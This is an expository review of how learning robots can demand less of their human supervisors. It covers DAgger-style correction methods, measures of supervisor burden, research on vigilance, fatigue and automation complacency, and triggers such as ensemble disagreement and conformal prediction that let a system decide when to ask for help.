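# How Learning Systems Can Demand Less of Their Human Supervisors

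## What supervising a learning system involves and what it costs

A learning system is a machine or program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by an engineer. While it learns, and often long afterwards, a person supervises it by watching what it does, responding to its requests for help and correcting its mistakes. People have limited attention and can each supervise only so many machines, so researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have worked for well over a decade on ways to reduce the supervision needed.

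Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, taught a robot arm to pick up a plug from a table and push it into a power strip. A person first steered the arm through the job 20 times with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the user pushes and twists to move the arm. Then the arm tried by itself, at ten motion commands a second, while the person watched. When an attempt was going wrong, the person took over with the SpaceMouse, either nudging the arm and letting go or finishing the job. The program learned from all of this throughout the session. After about 41 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in nine attempts out of ten without help, and interventions then fell to zero.

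The program that turns camera images into motion commands is the policy, the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. It is usually a neural network. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy what a person did in recorded demonstrations. Luo and colleagues combine it with reinforcement learning, which trains on success and failure, but the supervisor's job is much the same either way. An intervention is an episode in which the supervisor takes control, corrects an action or blocks it. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts any unbroken run of steps with human input as one intervention, so a brief correction and a long takeover count the same.

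Supervision of the plug-inserting arm is human-gated, meaning the supervisor watches all the time and decides when to step in. The alternative is system-gated supervision ("robot-gated" in robotics papers), in which the system measures something, such as how unfamiliar the scene is, and calls the supervisor when the measurement crosses a threshold. The measured quantity and its threshold together make up the trigger.

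### Why demonstrations are not enough

Training a policy only on recorded demonstrations frees the supervisor once the recording is done, but it gives the policy almost no examples of recovering from difficulties, because a skilled demonstrator rarely gets into them. The policy copies well as long as it sees what the demonstrator saw. When it makes a small error, the camera shows a scene that no demonstration contains, and the next action is close to a guess, which takes the machine even further from the demonstrated scenes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how these mistakes compound, in the worst case with the square of the length of the task.

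They also show it happening in two video games. In a kart race on a track that floats in space, a policy that had learned from a person's laps kept driving off the edge, and more laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros. the trained character got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped from a comfortable distance, so no example covered the case of standing right up against one. (That second expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internals. Such a simulated supervisor usually neither tires nor errs, and a great deal of the evidence in this field rests on one.)

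Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recording.
2. That policy performs the task itself, errors included, and the computer records every situation it gets into.
3. For each of those situations, the expert supplies the action that would have been right.
4. These answers join all the earlier data, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
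5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the researcher keeps the policy that does best in a final check.

With one lap of driving per round, about 1,000 data points, the kart had stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds.

Step 3 suits a program better than a person, because a person steers a car by feeling it respond and adjusting. In the plain form of DAgger, the expert's steering doesn't control the car, so the expert can't feel it respond. In another variant, a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether to carry out the expert's action or the policy's. The car then seems to respond late, and people change how they steer. A half-trained policy also controls a real vehicle for part of the time. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018; HG stands for human-gated) lets the person decide when to switch. The policy drives until the expert sees it heading into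 danger. The expert then turns the steering wheel to take control, brings the car back to a safe position without interference, and presses a button to hand control back. The computer records only what the expert did during these rescues. At the end of the round, it adds these recordings to the earlier data and trains the next policy.

Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars, with a safety driver watching throughout. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy trained on demonstrations alone had one collision and left the road six times. The test covered just five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat the results as little more than a reason for further testing. In their simulator, where they could run more trials, HG-DAgger also learned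 faster and more steadily. They caution that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot spot danger and react quickly, a restriction that matters for everything built on it.

HG-DAgger is still a standard point of comparison in 2026, and newer experiments support the idea that corrections teach more per minute than demonstrations do. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) trained a two-armed robot on seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box. Thirty demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 30.9%. Ten further demonstrations took about 466 seconds per task and raised it to 56.0%. Two rounds of corrections took 180 seconds and raised it to 68.6% when the operator chose when to step in, and took 123 seconds and raised it to 80.0% when the system chose. These times include only the periods when the operator had the controls. When the operator chose when to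 step in, somebody also had to watch the rest of every run for trouble, and the comparison leaves out that time.

### Four things that take the supervisor's time

Continuous watching is the part of supervision that is easiest to leave out. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), training took between one and two and a half hours for tasks such as assembling a timing belt. In the similar set-up of *Q-OIL* (2026), the supervisor watches for a robot that is about to fail, is stuck or has stopped making progress, and also puts the objects back by hand before every new attempt. Counts of interventions or corrective actions include none of this work. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes passive monitoring from active operation. Its method cuts the operation to about a tenth by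 having an automatic assistant do most of the demonstrating, but a person still monitors the robot in case it is about to fail.

The effort of monitoring can be measured by its effect on other work. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) reports the percentage increase in the time people took to complete a robot-arm task when they also had to monitor something else, and how accurately and quickly they responded to what they were monitoring. This captures the effort better than timing how long people use the controls, but it requires a purpose-built experiment. It also doesn't show what happens over a long shift, as attention to rare events fades.

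Switching attention is a separate burden on the supervisor. Each change of control between system and supervisor is a context switch. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) note that the supervisor has to interrupt other work, get hold of the controls, and find out what is going on before doing anything useful. If the robot is at the other end of a hall, the supervisor also has to walk to it. Researchers measure this burden by multiplying the number of switches by a delay, which they often assume.

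Nearly every paper measures how much correcting the person does, because the computer records it anyway. Some papers count actions or time steps, and others count seconds at the controls. Luo, Wang and colleagues report an intervention rate for the plug experiment, which is the average share of steps in an attempt that the person controlled. These quantities can move in different directions, since a method may halve the number of interventions but double the length of each.

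When the system asks for help, the supervisor also has to work out what prompted the request and whether anything is wrong. This is most of the job when supervising software that asks permission before it acts. A rough measure of the burden is how often the requests are unnecessary. Tang and Zhi ran their robot ten times on a task that it could finish alone, and a version of LazyDAgger's trigger called for help in eight of the runs. Such a request may need only a brief correction, or none, and still interrupt whatever the person was doing.

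None of these measures captures how hard the work feels. Researchers mostly measure that with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they did. The "raw" version averages the six, while the weighted version gives more weight to the scales people say mattered most in the task. The questionnaire depends on honest and comparable self-report, so an experiment with a simulated supervisor can yield counts and steps but not a workload score. Workload ratings do not always agree with the other measures. Smith and colleagues had 14 novices correct a robot under two schemes, one of which blended the person's commands with the policy's. Blending made data collection faster, but the novices' ratings, which included a weighted NASA-TLX, showed no difference.

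### A formula for the burden

Supervisor burden, in its full sense, is the total time that supervision takes, including the time lost in switching to it and away from it. The usual formula for it comes from Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, a method for keeping interventions within a budget, a limit that the supervisor sets in advance:

B = C × (L + I)

C is the expected number of interventions in an episode, where an intervention is a transfer of control from the system to the supervisor. L is the total delay from switching control to the supervisor and back in one intervention. I is the expected number of actions the supervisor takes in one intervention. Time is measured in time steps, and one action takes one time step.

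(The same group's LazyDAgger paper has an earlier version, B = L × C + D, where D is the total number of supervisor actions. There C counts switches in both directions and L is the delay for a single switch. The two versions give the same answer once one allows for this, but a value of L from one paper does not carry over to the other.)

Suppose the delay is 15 steps and the policy needs 100 steps of correction. If they come as 20 interventions of 5 steps each, the burden is 20 × (15 + 5) = 400 steps. If they come as 5 interventions of 20 steps each, it is 5 × (15 + 20) = 175. The amount of correction is the same, so the difference of 225 steps comes entirely from switching. The 5 longer interventions could stretch to 65 steps each, or 325 corrective steps in all, before their burden matched that of the 20 short ones. Fewer, longer interventions therefore reduce the burden, but the size of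 the reduction depends heavily on the delay. With no delay, the burden is 100 steps in both cases.

The formula counts switching and correcting, but not watching or deciding whether a request deserved an answer, and it treats every step as equally tiring. A user study in the ThriftyDAgger paper shows how much this can matter. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots, each trying to thread a ring over a peg, for 350 steps under each of several methods. LazyDAgger is system-gated, so participants could play a card-matching game until a robot requested help. They made 10.0 interventions and 219.5 corrective actions on average. With HG-DAgger they had no game and watched all three robots, making 10.6 interventions and 198.0 corrective actions. At a delay of 15 steps, the formula gives HG-DAgger a slightly lower burden, 357 steps against about 370, and its burden stays lower for any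 delay up to about 35 steps. Yet participants rated HG-DAgger clearly worse for both mental demand and frustration.

Hoque and colleagues put this down to the difficulty of keeping track of three robots at once, and the time records fit that explanation. With HG-DAgger, participants were at the controls for an average of 533 seconds in a 793-second session. They spent the other 260 seconds watching, which the paper's main comparison does not count as human time. The number of interventions also matters. SafeDAgger, an older system-gated method that requested help 22.1 times, got poor ratings too, and participants complained about repeated requests in very similar situations. The study had only ten participants, who answered just two of the six NASA-TLX scales, and someone watching a single robot might mind it much less.

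## Attention and fatigue in people who watch automation

The HG-DAgger sessions in that study lasted about 13 minutes, so they don't show how well people can supervise a learning robot for a whole morning. Psychologists have known since the Second World War that people get worse at watching as time passes. Their experiments use radar screens, cockpits, cars and sonar images, and rarely learning systems. They are still relevant, because many ways of reducing supervision leave a person with less to do but the same duty to notice trouble.

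### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the test Mackworth devised and reported in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one equal step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report it. Shalev says it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes (others say 12 per half-hour), so at most about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

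Detections fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. People who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered completely. In another version, participants also had to listen for a telephone call. Waiting for it made them miss more of the clock's skips, but when the call came an hour into the watch and the caller urged them to try harder, they suddenly caught far more. Giving other participants a second display showing an aircraft, and a warning to expect more signals while it crossed a danger zone, made no difference.

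People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Its existence is more certain than its size. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared the results of 37 studies of simple visual signals. For signals that stay still, such as a spot of light, the decline was rapid but small, and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Teichner also considered the data poor because most participants had barely practised, few experimenters had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, and averages over 10 to 30 minutes hid the steepest part of the decline.

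Newer reviews describe a similar curve. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites a 15% drop in detection within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of partly automated driving, places most of the decline in the first 15 minutes. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), the smooth curve describes groups but rarely individuals. Long watches, lack of sleep, and signals that are rare or hard to make out all tend to make the decline worse.

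When a person's detection rate falls, they may no longer perceive the signals, or they may perceive them but have become more reluctant to report them. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits, but many don't. Hemmerich and colleagues report that in the studies that do, growing caution and momentary lapses of attention explain the decline more consistently than loss of perception does. If the same holds for human-gated supervision, a tired supervisor may still see the gripper drifting off target but wait longer before taking the controls.

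Some researchers suspect that the decrement occurs largely because laboratory tasks are dull, imposed by someone else, and inconsequential. Consistent with this, people who examined mammograms for signs of cancer, where a miss has serious consequences, showed no loss of sensitivity over time. But studies of automated driving and military surveillance have found declines under realistic conditions. Supervising a robot probably falls somewhere between the clock test and these jobs, because the signals are more varied than a skipping pointer and the supervisor often has to put objects back between attempts, which breaks the monotony.

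The mistakes a supervisor watches for become rarer as the policy improves. In the plug-inserting experiment of Luo, Wang and colleagues, interventions fell to zero after about 41 minutes of training. Most of the decline in vigilance has usually happened by that point in a continuous watch, so mistakes become rarest at about the time they are hardest for the supervisor to catch.

### Exhausted, bored or thinking about something else

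Psychologists disagree about why the decrement occurs. According to the resource-depletion account, watching for something rare is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than the person can replenish them. Experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines support this. According to the underload account, watching is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so people withdraw from the task and carry it out mindlessly. According to the mind-wandering account, the withdrawn attention also goes to unrelated thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues support these last two views by citing experiments in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once, and others in which people reported more off-task thoughts over time.

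Adding work should help show whether attention declines because of exhaustion or boredom, since it should tire an exhausted person further but rouse a bored one. The results are mixed, apparently because the type of work matters. Fainter signals tend to make performance decline faster, while more varied signals have improved it.

The depletion account has trouble explaining the effect of Mackworth's telephone call. If people had run out of some mental fuel, a message telling them to try harder should not have restored it. Rewards have a similar but brief effect. A defender of depletion could reply that people were drawing on a reserve, but brain measurements give that reply little support. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, point out that the brain's total energy use stays remarkably constant whether a person is working on a task or resting.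 They suggest that prolonged attention leaves a growing load on the connections between brain cells, which would make long effort tiring without any fuel running out.

According to a newer theory, the resource-control account, the amount of mental resources stays constant during a watch, but the control that keeps attention on the task fades. The theory treats mind wandering as the mind's normal state. This fits both the telephone call and the increase in off-task thoughts. The theory has some experimental support, but it has had few tests and doesn't clearly explain why control would fade. One possible reason is that people weigh the value of continuing against that of whatever else they could be doing, perhaps without being aware of it.

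The evidence supports mental-fuel theories least, but it doesn't settle which of the others is right. The disagreement matters for design. A designer should give people less watching to do if it exhausts them, but if it bores them, taking away the few remaining interventions could make their supervision worse.

### Three kinds of fatigue

Chong and Baldwin distinguish active, passive and sleep-related fatigue. Active fatigue comes from sustained high demand, so a person who spends an hour steering a half-trained robot out of trouble risks it. Passive fatigue comes from monotony and low arousal, and is likely to affect someone watching a robot that nearly always succeeds. Sleep-related fatigue depends on how long a person has been awake and the time of day by their body clock, so a supervisor can have it even on a shift that is neither hectic nor dull.

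Partly automated driving is a good setting for studying passive fatigue. The car steers and keeps its distance, and the driver watches in case it fails to respond to something. In one analysis of such a car on real roads, the driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles. The driver's job is quite similar to human-gated supervision of a robot late in its training, except that the driver has much less time to react and could be hurt.

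After automated drives, people usually report less engagement and more mind wandering than after driving themselves. Their reactions to emergencies are typically slower too, and they slow further as the drive goes on. Yet their scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire go down. McWilliams and Ward caution that the questionnaire was designed to measure workload, not vigilance. A lower score in a robotics paper therefore shows that supervision felt easier, but the supervisor may still have become worse at it. The driving evidence also has weaknesses. Of the 20 papers in the review, 18 used simulators, and nine staged only one emergency per driver, which makes it hard to follow how any one person's reactions change.

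In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 36 military personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours. In four sessions, the last at seven in the morning after a night without sleep, the participants searched sonar images of the seabed for objects resembling real threats. In three of the sessions, a program drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each suggestion. The program missed some targets and circled some harmless objects.

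Tiredness had little effect on how many targets participants found. With the program's help, they found 79% when rested and 78% in the final session, although their average sleepiness rating had risen from about 4 to 8 on a nine-point scale. But they became worse at judging their own work. Their confidence in false identifications rose while their confidence in correct ones stayed about the same, so a high confidence rating became a weaker sign that they were right.

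The experiment doesn't show whether the program protected participants from fatigue, because nobody searched without it while tired. When participants were rested, their hit rate was 79% both with and without the program. Everyone also did the tired sessions last, so practice may have made up for some of the fatigue. Participants set their own pace and could go back and change their answers, so the task is a fair model for reviewing recordings of a robot's attempts but a poor one for stopping a moving arm. Still, a tired reviewer who misjudges which answers are doubtful is a problem for any system that uses the reviewer's confidence to decide what needs a second look.

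### Complacency and the out-of-the-loop problem

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the human part of it harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch a process that seldom goes wrong, which people do badly. Taking over when it does go wrong requires skills that fade without practice, and better automation leaves fewer chances to practise. The operator also tends to take over at the worst moment, when something unusual is happening and the automation has failed to handle it.

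Watching a reliable system also changes how people divide their attention. In this research, complacency means relying on automation uncritically, as though it were more capable than it is. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an early experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Volunteers who were not pilots used a flight simulator, where they had to keep the aircraft on target, manage fuel, and monitor the aircraft's systems for faults. They detected over 70% of the faults when they did the monitoring by hand. When automation took over the monitoring and sometimes failed, they were supposed to notice the failures and step in, but their detection rate dropped substantially. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only job.

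Complacency in that experiment looks more like a decision about where to direct attention than like laziness. This is consistent with other studies, in which operators looked at raw instrument readings less often when automation was interpreting them. Many designs for learning robots deliberately create the condition in which detection fell, because the main attraction of system-gated supervision is that the supervisor can do other work. This is reasonable as long as the trigger works. But the supervisor will probably not notice the mistakes that the trigger misses, so a designer shouldn't count on the person to catch them.

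The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of understanding and taking over a task that automation has been doing. A person can lose track of what is happening, what it means, or what will happen next. Gouraud and colleagues describe an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed in clear weather after its crew, preoccupied with a red light, failed to notice that the autopilot was off and the plane was losing height. In a laboratory experiment by Wickens and Kessel, people whom automation had removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately than people who had kept it. In other laboratory work, air traffic controllers who only watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft.

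Mind wandering may be part of the reason people monitor automation poorly. In a study of pilots flying a simulated approach to landing, those with more automation and nothing to do spent the spare time thinking about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether trusting the system frees the mind to wander or a wandering mind makes it easier to trust the system.

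*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) shows how waiting itself affects people. Twelve participants supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Whenever it made a large change to altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they pressed one of two keys to indicate whether it had followed a simple rule. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. Cameras recorded the participants' eye movements.

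People responded about three milliseconds more slowly for every extra second they waited for a change, a difference of roughly a quarter of a second between the shortest wait and the longest. Before a change that came after a long wait, their eyes moved around the display less and rested longer in one place. As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer, but their responses did not slow down. So drifting away from the task and getting tired seem to affect the eyes differently, at least on average. But a program that used these eye measurements to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

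The participants' judgements were about 90% correct, however long the wait. That figure excludes the changes to which they did not respond at all, about a tenth of the total, and failing to notice a change is the most dangerous error a supervisor can make. The experiment had only 12 participants, a rest halfway through and no wait longer than a minute and a half, so it probably shows a mild form of disengagement.

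The autopilot setting is also the closest of these to the job of approving or rejecting a learning system's decisions. The real job is harder, because the autopilot could fail only by breaking one simple rule, whereas a learning policy changes with every round of training. It may stop making the mistakes the supervisor has learned to expect and start making others. A supervisor who has not been watching closely will then take over a machine that behaves differently from the one they remember.

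### When alarms come too often

A sensitive alarm can catch rare events that people would miss, but it can also raise frequent false alarms, which teach people to respond late or not at all. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. In one simulated drone task described by Smith and colleagues in their undersea paper, operators complied with alerts more slowly and less accurately when the false alarm rate was high.

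The kind of false alarm matters as well as the number. In another experiment, an automated aid missed 20% of targets and had a false alarm rate of 40%. When its errors came on easy cases, people trusted and relied on it less, even though it was perfect on the difficult cases, where they needed it most. But luggage screeners detected threats more accurately when the false alarms involved objects that looked clearly different from the threats, perhaps because such alarms were easy to dismiss and kept the screeners engaged.

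Even when rested, the undersea searchers rejected about 22% of their imperfect assistant's correct suggestions and accepted about 27% of its wrong ones. Neither rate changed reliably with fatigue. A person who checks automated warnings therefore catches some of the wrong ones but also rejects some of the correct ones.

When danger is rare, most alarms will be false, even if the trigger is good. Suppose a trigger misses 5% of dangerous actions and stops 5% of harmless ones. If one action in ten is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions it stops 950 dangerous ones and 450 harmless ones, so about a third of its alarms are false. If one in a hundred is dangerous, it stops 95 dangerous actions and 495 harmless ones, and 84% of its alarms are false. If one in a thousand is dangerous, 98% of its alarms are false.

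A learning system moves along this scale as it improves. If the trigger stays the same while the policy makes fewer dangerous mistakes, a growing proportion of the requests are pointless, and the supervisor learns to expect that. The participants who complained about SafeDAgger's repeated requests had been supervising for only a few minutes. Over weeks, the same annoyance could lead supervisors to approve whatever appears out of habit, which is especially concerning when an AI agent asks permission to run a dangerous command. Raising the threshold as the policy improves would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

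### Is there a best level of demand?

Since both too little and too much demand can harm attention, there may be a best level in between. Textbook diagrams show this as an upside-down U, with performance highest at a moderate load. The version in McWilliams and Ward illustrates the idea and is not fitted to data.

Few studies have directly tested whether people perform best under an intermediate mental load. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one in which performance declined markedly under low and high loads but held steady under an intermediate one. A later study did not reproduce the effect. Both studies come from projects connected to the reviewers, so unfamiliar methods are unlikely to explain the failure. Ficarella and colleagues found that people responded fastest after the shortest waits, with no sign that eight seconds was too short. But they fitted a straight line to the waiting times,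 which could not have shown that an intermediate wait was best, and their task was probably too light to overload anyone.

In *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) reviewed 34 studies and concluded that controllers disengage when they have too little to do and lose precision when they have too much. Directing many aircraft at once is more like supervising a fleet of robots than watching a single robot arm, although pilots can correct their own mistakes. Most of the studies used simulators, typically with 10 to 30 participants.

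Twenty of the studies built computer models to recognise states such as fatigue or overload from brain activity, eye movements and similar signals, with reported accuracies from 64% to 100%. Most tested a model on the same people whose data had trained it, and none validated a model of vigilance in live operations. Aich and colleagues add that current monitoring systems cannot reliably tell an underloaded controller from an overloaded one. This is a serious obstacle to automatically keeping a supervisor's workload at the best level, because underload and overload call for opposite responses.

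The evidence supports avoiding the extremes, but it doesn't establish an ideal number of interventions per hour, and there may not be one. The same load can be light for one person and heavy for another, and a varied task affects attention differently from one that is just harder to see. The experiments also vary mental load, signal rate or waiting time, which are not quite the same as how often a robot needs help.

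The riskiest arrangement is probably to keep a person on continuous watch with almost nothing to do. Designers can instead release the supervisor from watching between requests and acknowledge that the trigger's misses will go uncorrected. Or they can keep the supervisor on watch and leave some worthwhile activity in the job, even if that raises the count of interventions. The burden formula always rates fewer interventions as better, because it has no term for how well the supervisor performs the next one.

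Inattention also makes a falling intervention count harder to interpret. Aich and colleagues observe that lapses of attention leave no trace in air traffic control records, and the same is true of intervention logs. The count falls when the policy makes fewer mistakes, but also when the supervisor stops noticing them. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing the policy without help, as Luo, Wang and colleagues did with their plug. Most experiments avoid the problem by using a simulated supervisor whose attention never declines, so their results don't include the effects of fatigue.

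## How a system decides when to ask for help

Ideally, a system would decide when to ask for help by comparing its next action with the one its supervisor would choose. It can't find out the supervisor's choice without asking, so practical systems rely on substitutes they can measure themselves.

### Predicting disagreement with the expert

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained one neural network to steer a simulated car from camera images and another to predict when that steering would be wrong. Their method is SafeDAgger, and they call the predicting network the safety policy. To train it, they took scenes for which they knew the expert's steering and computed for each:

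deviation = (policy's steering angle − expert's steering angle)²

A scene counted as unsafe if the deviation exceeded a threshold, τ, of 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho chose this value so that about a fifth of the early examples would count as unsafe. After training, the safety policy needs only the camera image. When it outputs "unsafe", the expert drives until it outputs "safe" again, and only the unsafe scenes join the training data.

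With the safety policy in place, even a steering policy that had learned only from recorded driving completed its laps on the test tracks. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without help, while ordinary DAgger improved more slowly on the same number of training examples. The expert was a program that knew where the other cars were and could take over instantly. A person needs some warning, so Zhang and Cho also tried a safety policy that predicted deviations one second ahead, with similar results, though one second is still very little for someone busy with something else.

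Disagreement with the expert is also only a rough guide to danger. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) points out that any single threshold τ is too strict when the system is far from danger and too lax when it is close to a wall. SafeDAgger's measure of deviation leaves out braking, so a policy that steers correctly but fails to brake for the car ahead counts as safe.

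The safety policy can also be wrong. Zhang and Cho expect it to be more reliable than the policy it checks, because telling a crowded road from an empty one is easier than steering. But its input comes from one of the steering network's inner layers. If that layer has no information about a hazard, the safety policy can't detect it either.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

EnsembleDAgger replaces the predicted deviation with a measure of the policy's uncertainty. It trains an ensemble of networks to do the same task and measures the variance of the actions they propose. The networks produce nearly the same action close to the training examples, but their actions diverge farther away, where the data doesn't constrain them to agree. When the variance exceeds a threshold, χ, the system hands control to the human.

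Suppose five networks output steering angles of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11. The variance is 0.00004, which is below the threshold χ of 0.05, so the system keeps driving. If they output −0.4, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the average is still 0.10, but the variance is 0.092, so the system asks for help.

In its full form, EnsembleDAgger also requires the ensemble's average action to be within τ of the expert's action. This works when the expert is a program that can always supply an action. A supervisor who is doing something else supplies no action to compare with, so only the doubt rule can trigger a request for help.

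The doubt rule relies on experts avoiding danger, which makes situations unlike their demonstrations more likely to be dangerous. Menda and colleagues compared it with the τ rule on a simulated pendulum, where they could map every situation in which each rule let the policy act. They set the thresholds so that both rules permitted the same number of situations. The doubt rule permitted situations close to the expert's demonstrations, while the τ rule permitted a scattered set, including dangerous situations in which the policy agreed with the expert by chance. On a harder task, a simulated running robot, the doubt rule also produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training.

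Ensembles raise false alarms when a task has several good solutions. If some networks have learned to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, they disagree strongly even though either plan would work. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) avoids this with a single diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise from random numbers step by step. The system asks for help when the policy's training loss on its proposed action is high, so having two good plans need not trigger a request.

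*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) describes a system that measures how far the current situation is from similar ones the expert has already labelled, without considering the actions. The system asks for help only if the distance is large. It asks its questions in a batch after each attempt, so they don't interrupt anyone. In simulated robot tasks, it needed up to 65% fewer expert answers than earlier selective methods. Nobody steps in during the attempt, so the method is unsuitable wherever a mistake could do damage.

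The doubt rule can also miss errors. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that it allows arbitrarily large errors in familiar situations, and that it treats familiarity as safety. This is a poor assumption for tasks in which the expert has to work close to danger, because the dangerous situations are familiar too. Menda and colleagues also give no method for choosing χ and τ. *CubeDAgger* (2025) explains that thresholds set by hand tend to be wrong because nobody knows in advance how much an ensemble will disagree. It adds a constraint during training that keeps the disagreement in line with the threshold.

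### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that chooses the threshold from data. It turns a model's confidence scores, however unreliable, into a shortlist that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that take their plans from a large language model. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

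1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Every option whose probability reaches a cut-off goes on the shortlist.
4. If the shortlist holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the supervisor to choose.

The cut-off comes from a calibration set of N example situations in which a person has marked the right option. The program scores each example as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. The user picks an acceptable failure rate, ε. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The cut-off is 1 minus that score.

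Take nine examples in which the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. With ε at 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score is 0.70, so the cut-off is 0.30. Now somebody tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, of which only the plastic one is safe to heat. What the robot does depends on the model's probabilities:

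| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | All other options | Shortlist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 | plastic, metal | asks |
| 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | plastic | acts correctly |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | metal | acts wrongly, without asking |

The method guarantees that the shortlist contains the right option in at least 1 − ε of new situations (80% here). If the supervisor always picks the right option when it is listed, the robot also completes at least that share of its tasks. The last row of the table shows one of the failures the guarantee allows. The guarantee limits the average rate of such failures but doesn't show which situations will produce them, and they could all occur in the most dangerous tasks.

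The guarantee also holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a very different one. It requires that the supervisor answer faithfully, that the model's text input describe the scene correctly, and that the robot be able to carry out the chosen step. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave a right option at any step.

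The system can meet its target even when the model's confidence is inaccurate, because the inaccuracy leads to longer shortlists and more questions. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured the last options on the list regardless of their content, the robot's plans still met the target of 85%, but the share of tasks that needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

Even with a better model, a robot arm needed frequent help in a test where it sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which its instructions only partly described. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of the trials, compared with 38% without any help, but it needed help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. With a simpler rule for deciding when to ask, its plans were equally good, but it asked at 72% of the steps and in every trial. Calibration also required labelling 400 examples, which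 took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

### Newer guarantees

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the planner picks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system draws ten possible motions from the robot's policy, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then judges which outcomes match the instruction. One of its options is "none of the above". If the model selects several different outcomes, the robot asks what the person meant. If the model selects only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take the controls and learns from the correction.

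Yuan and colleagues found that the judging model was badly overconfident when instructions were ambiguous or the robot couldn't do the task. When told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", the model tended to assume that the user was right-handed. Its probabilities improved when the researchers had it first list what the user might mean.

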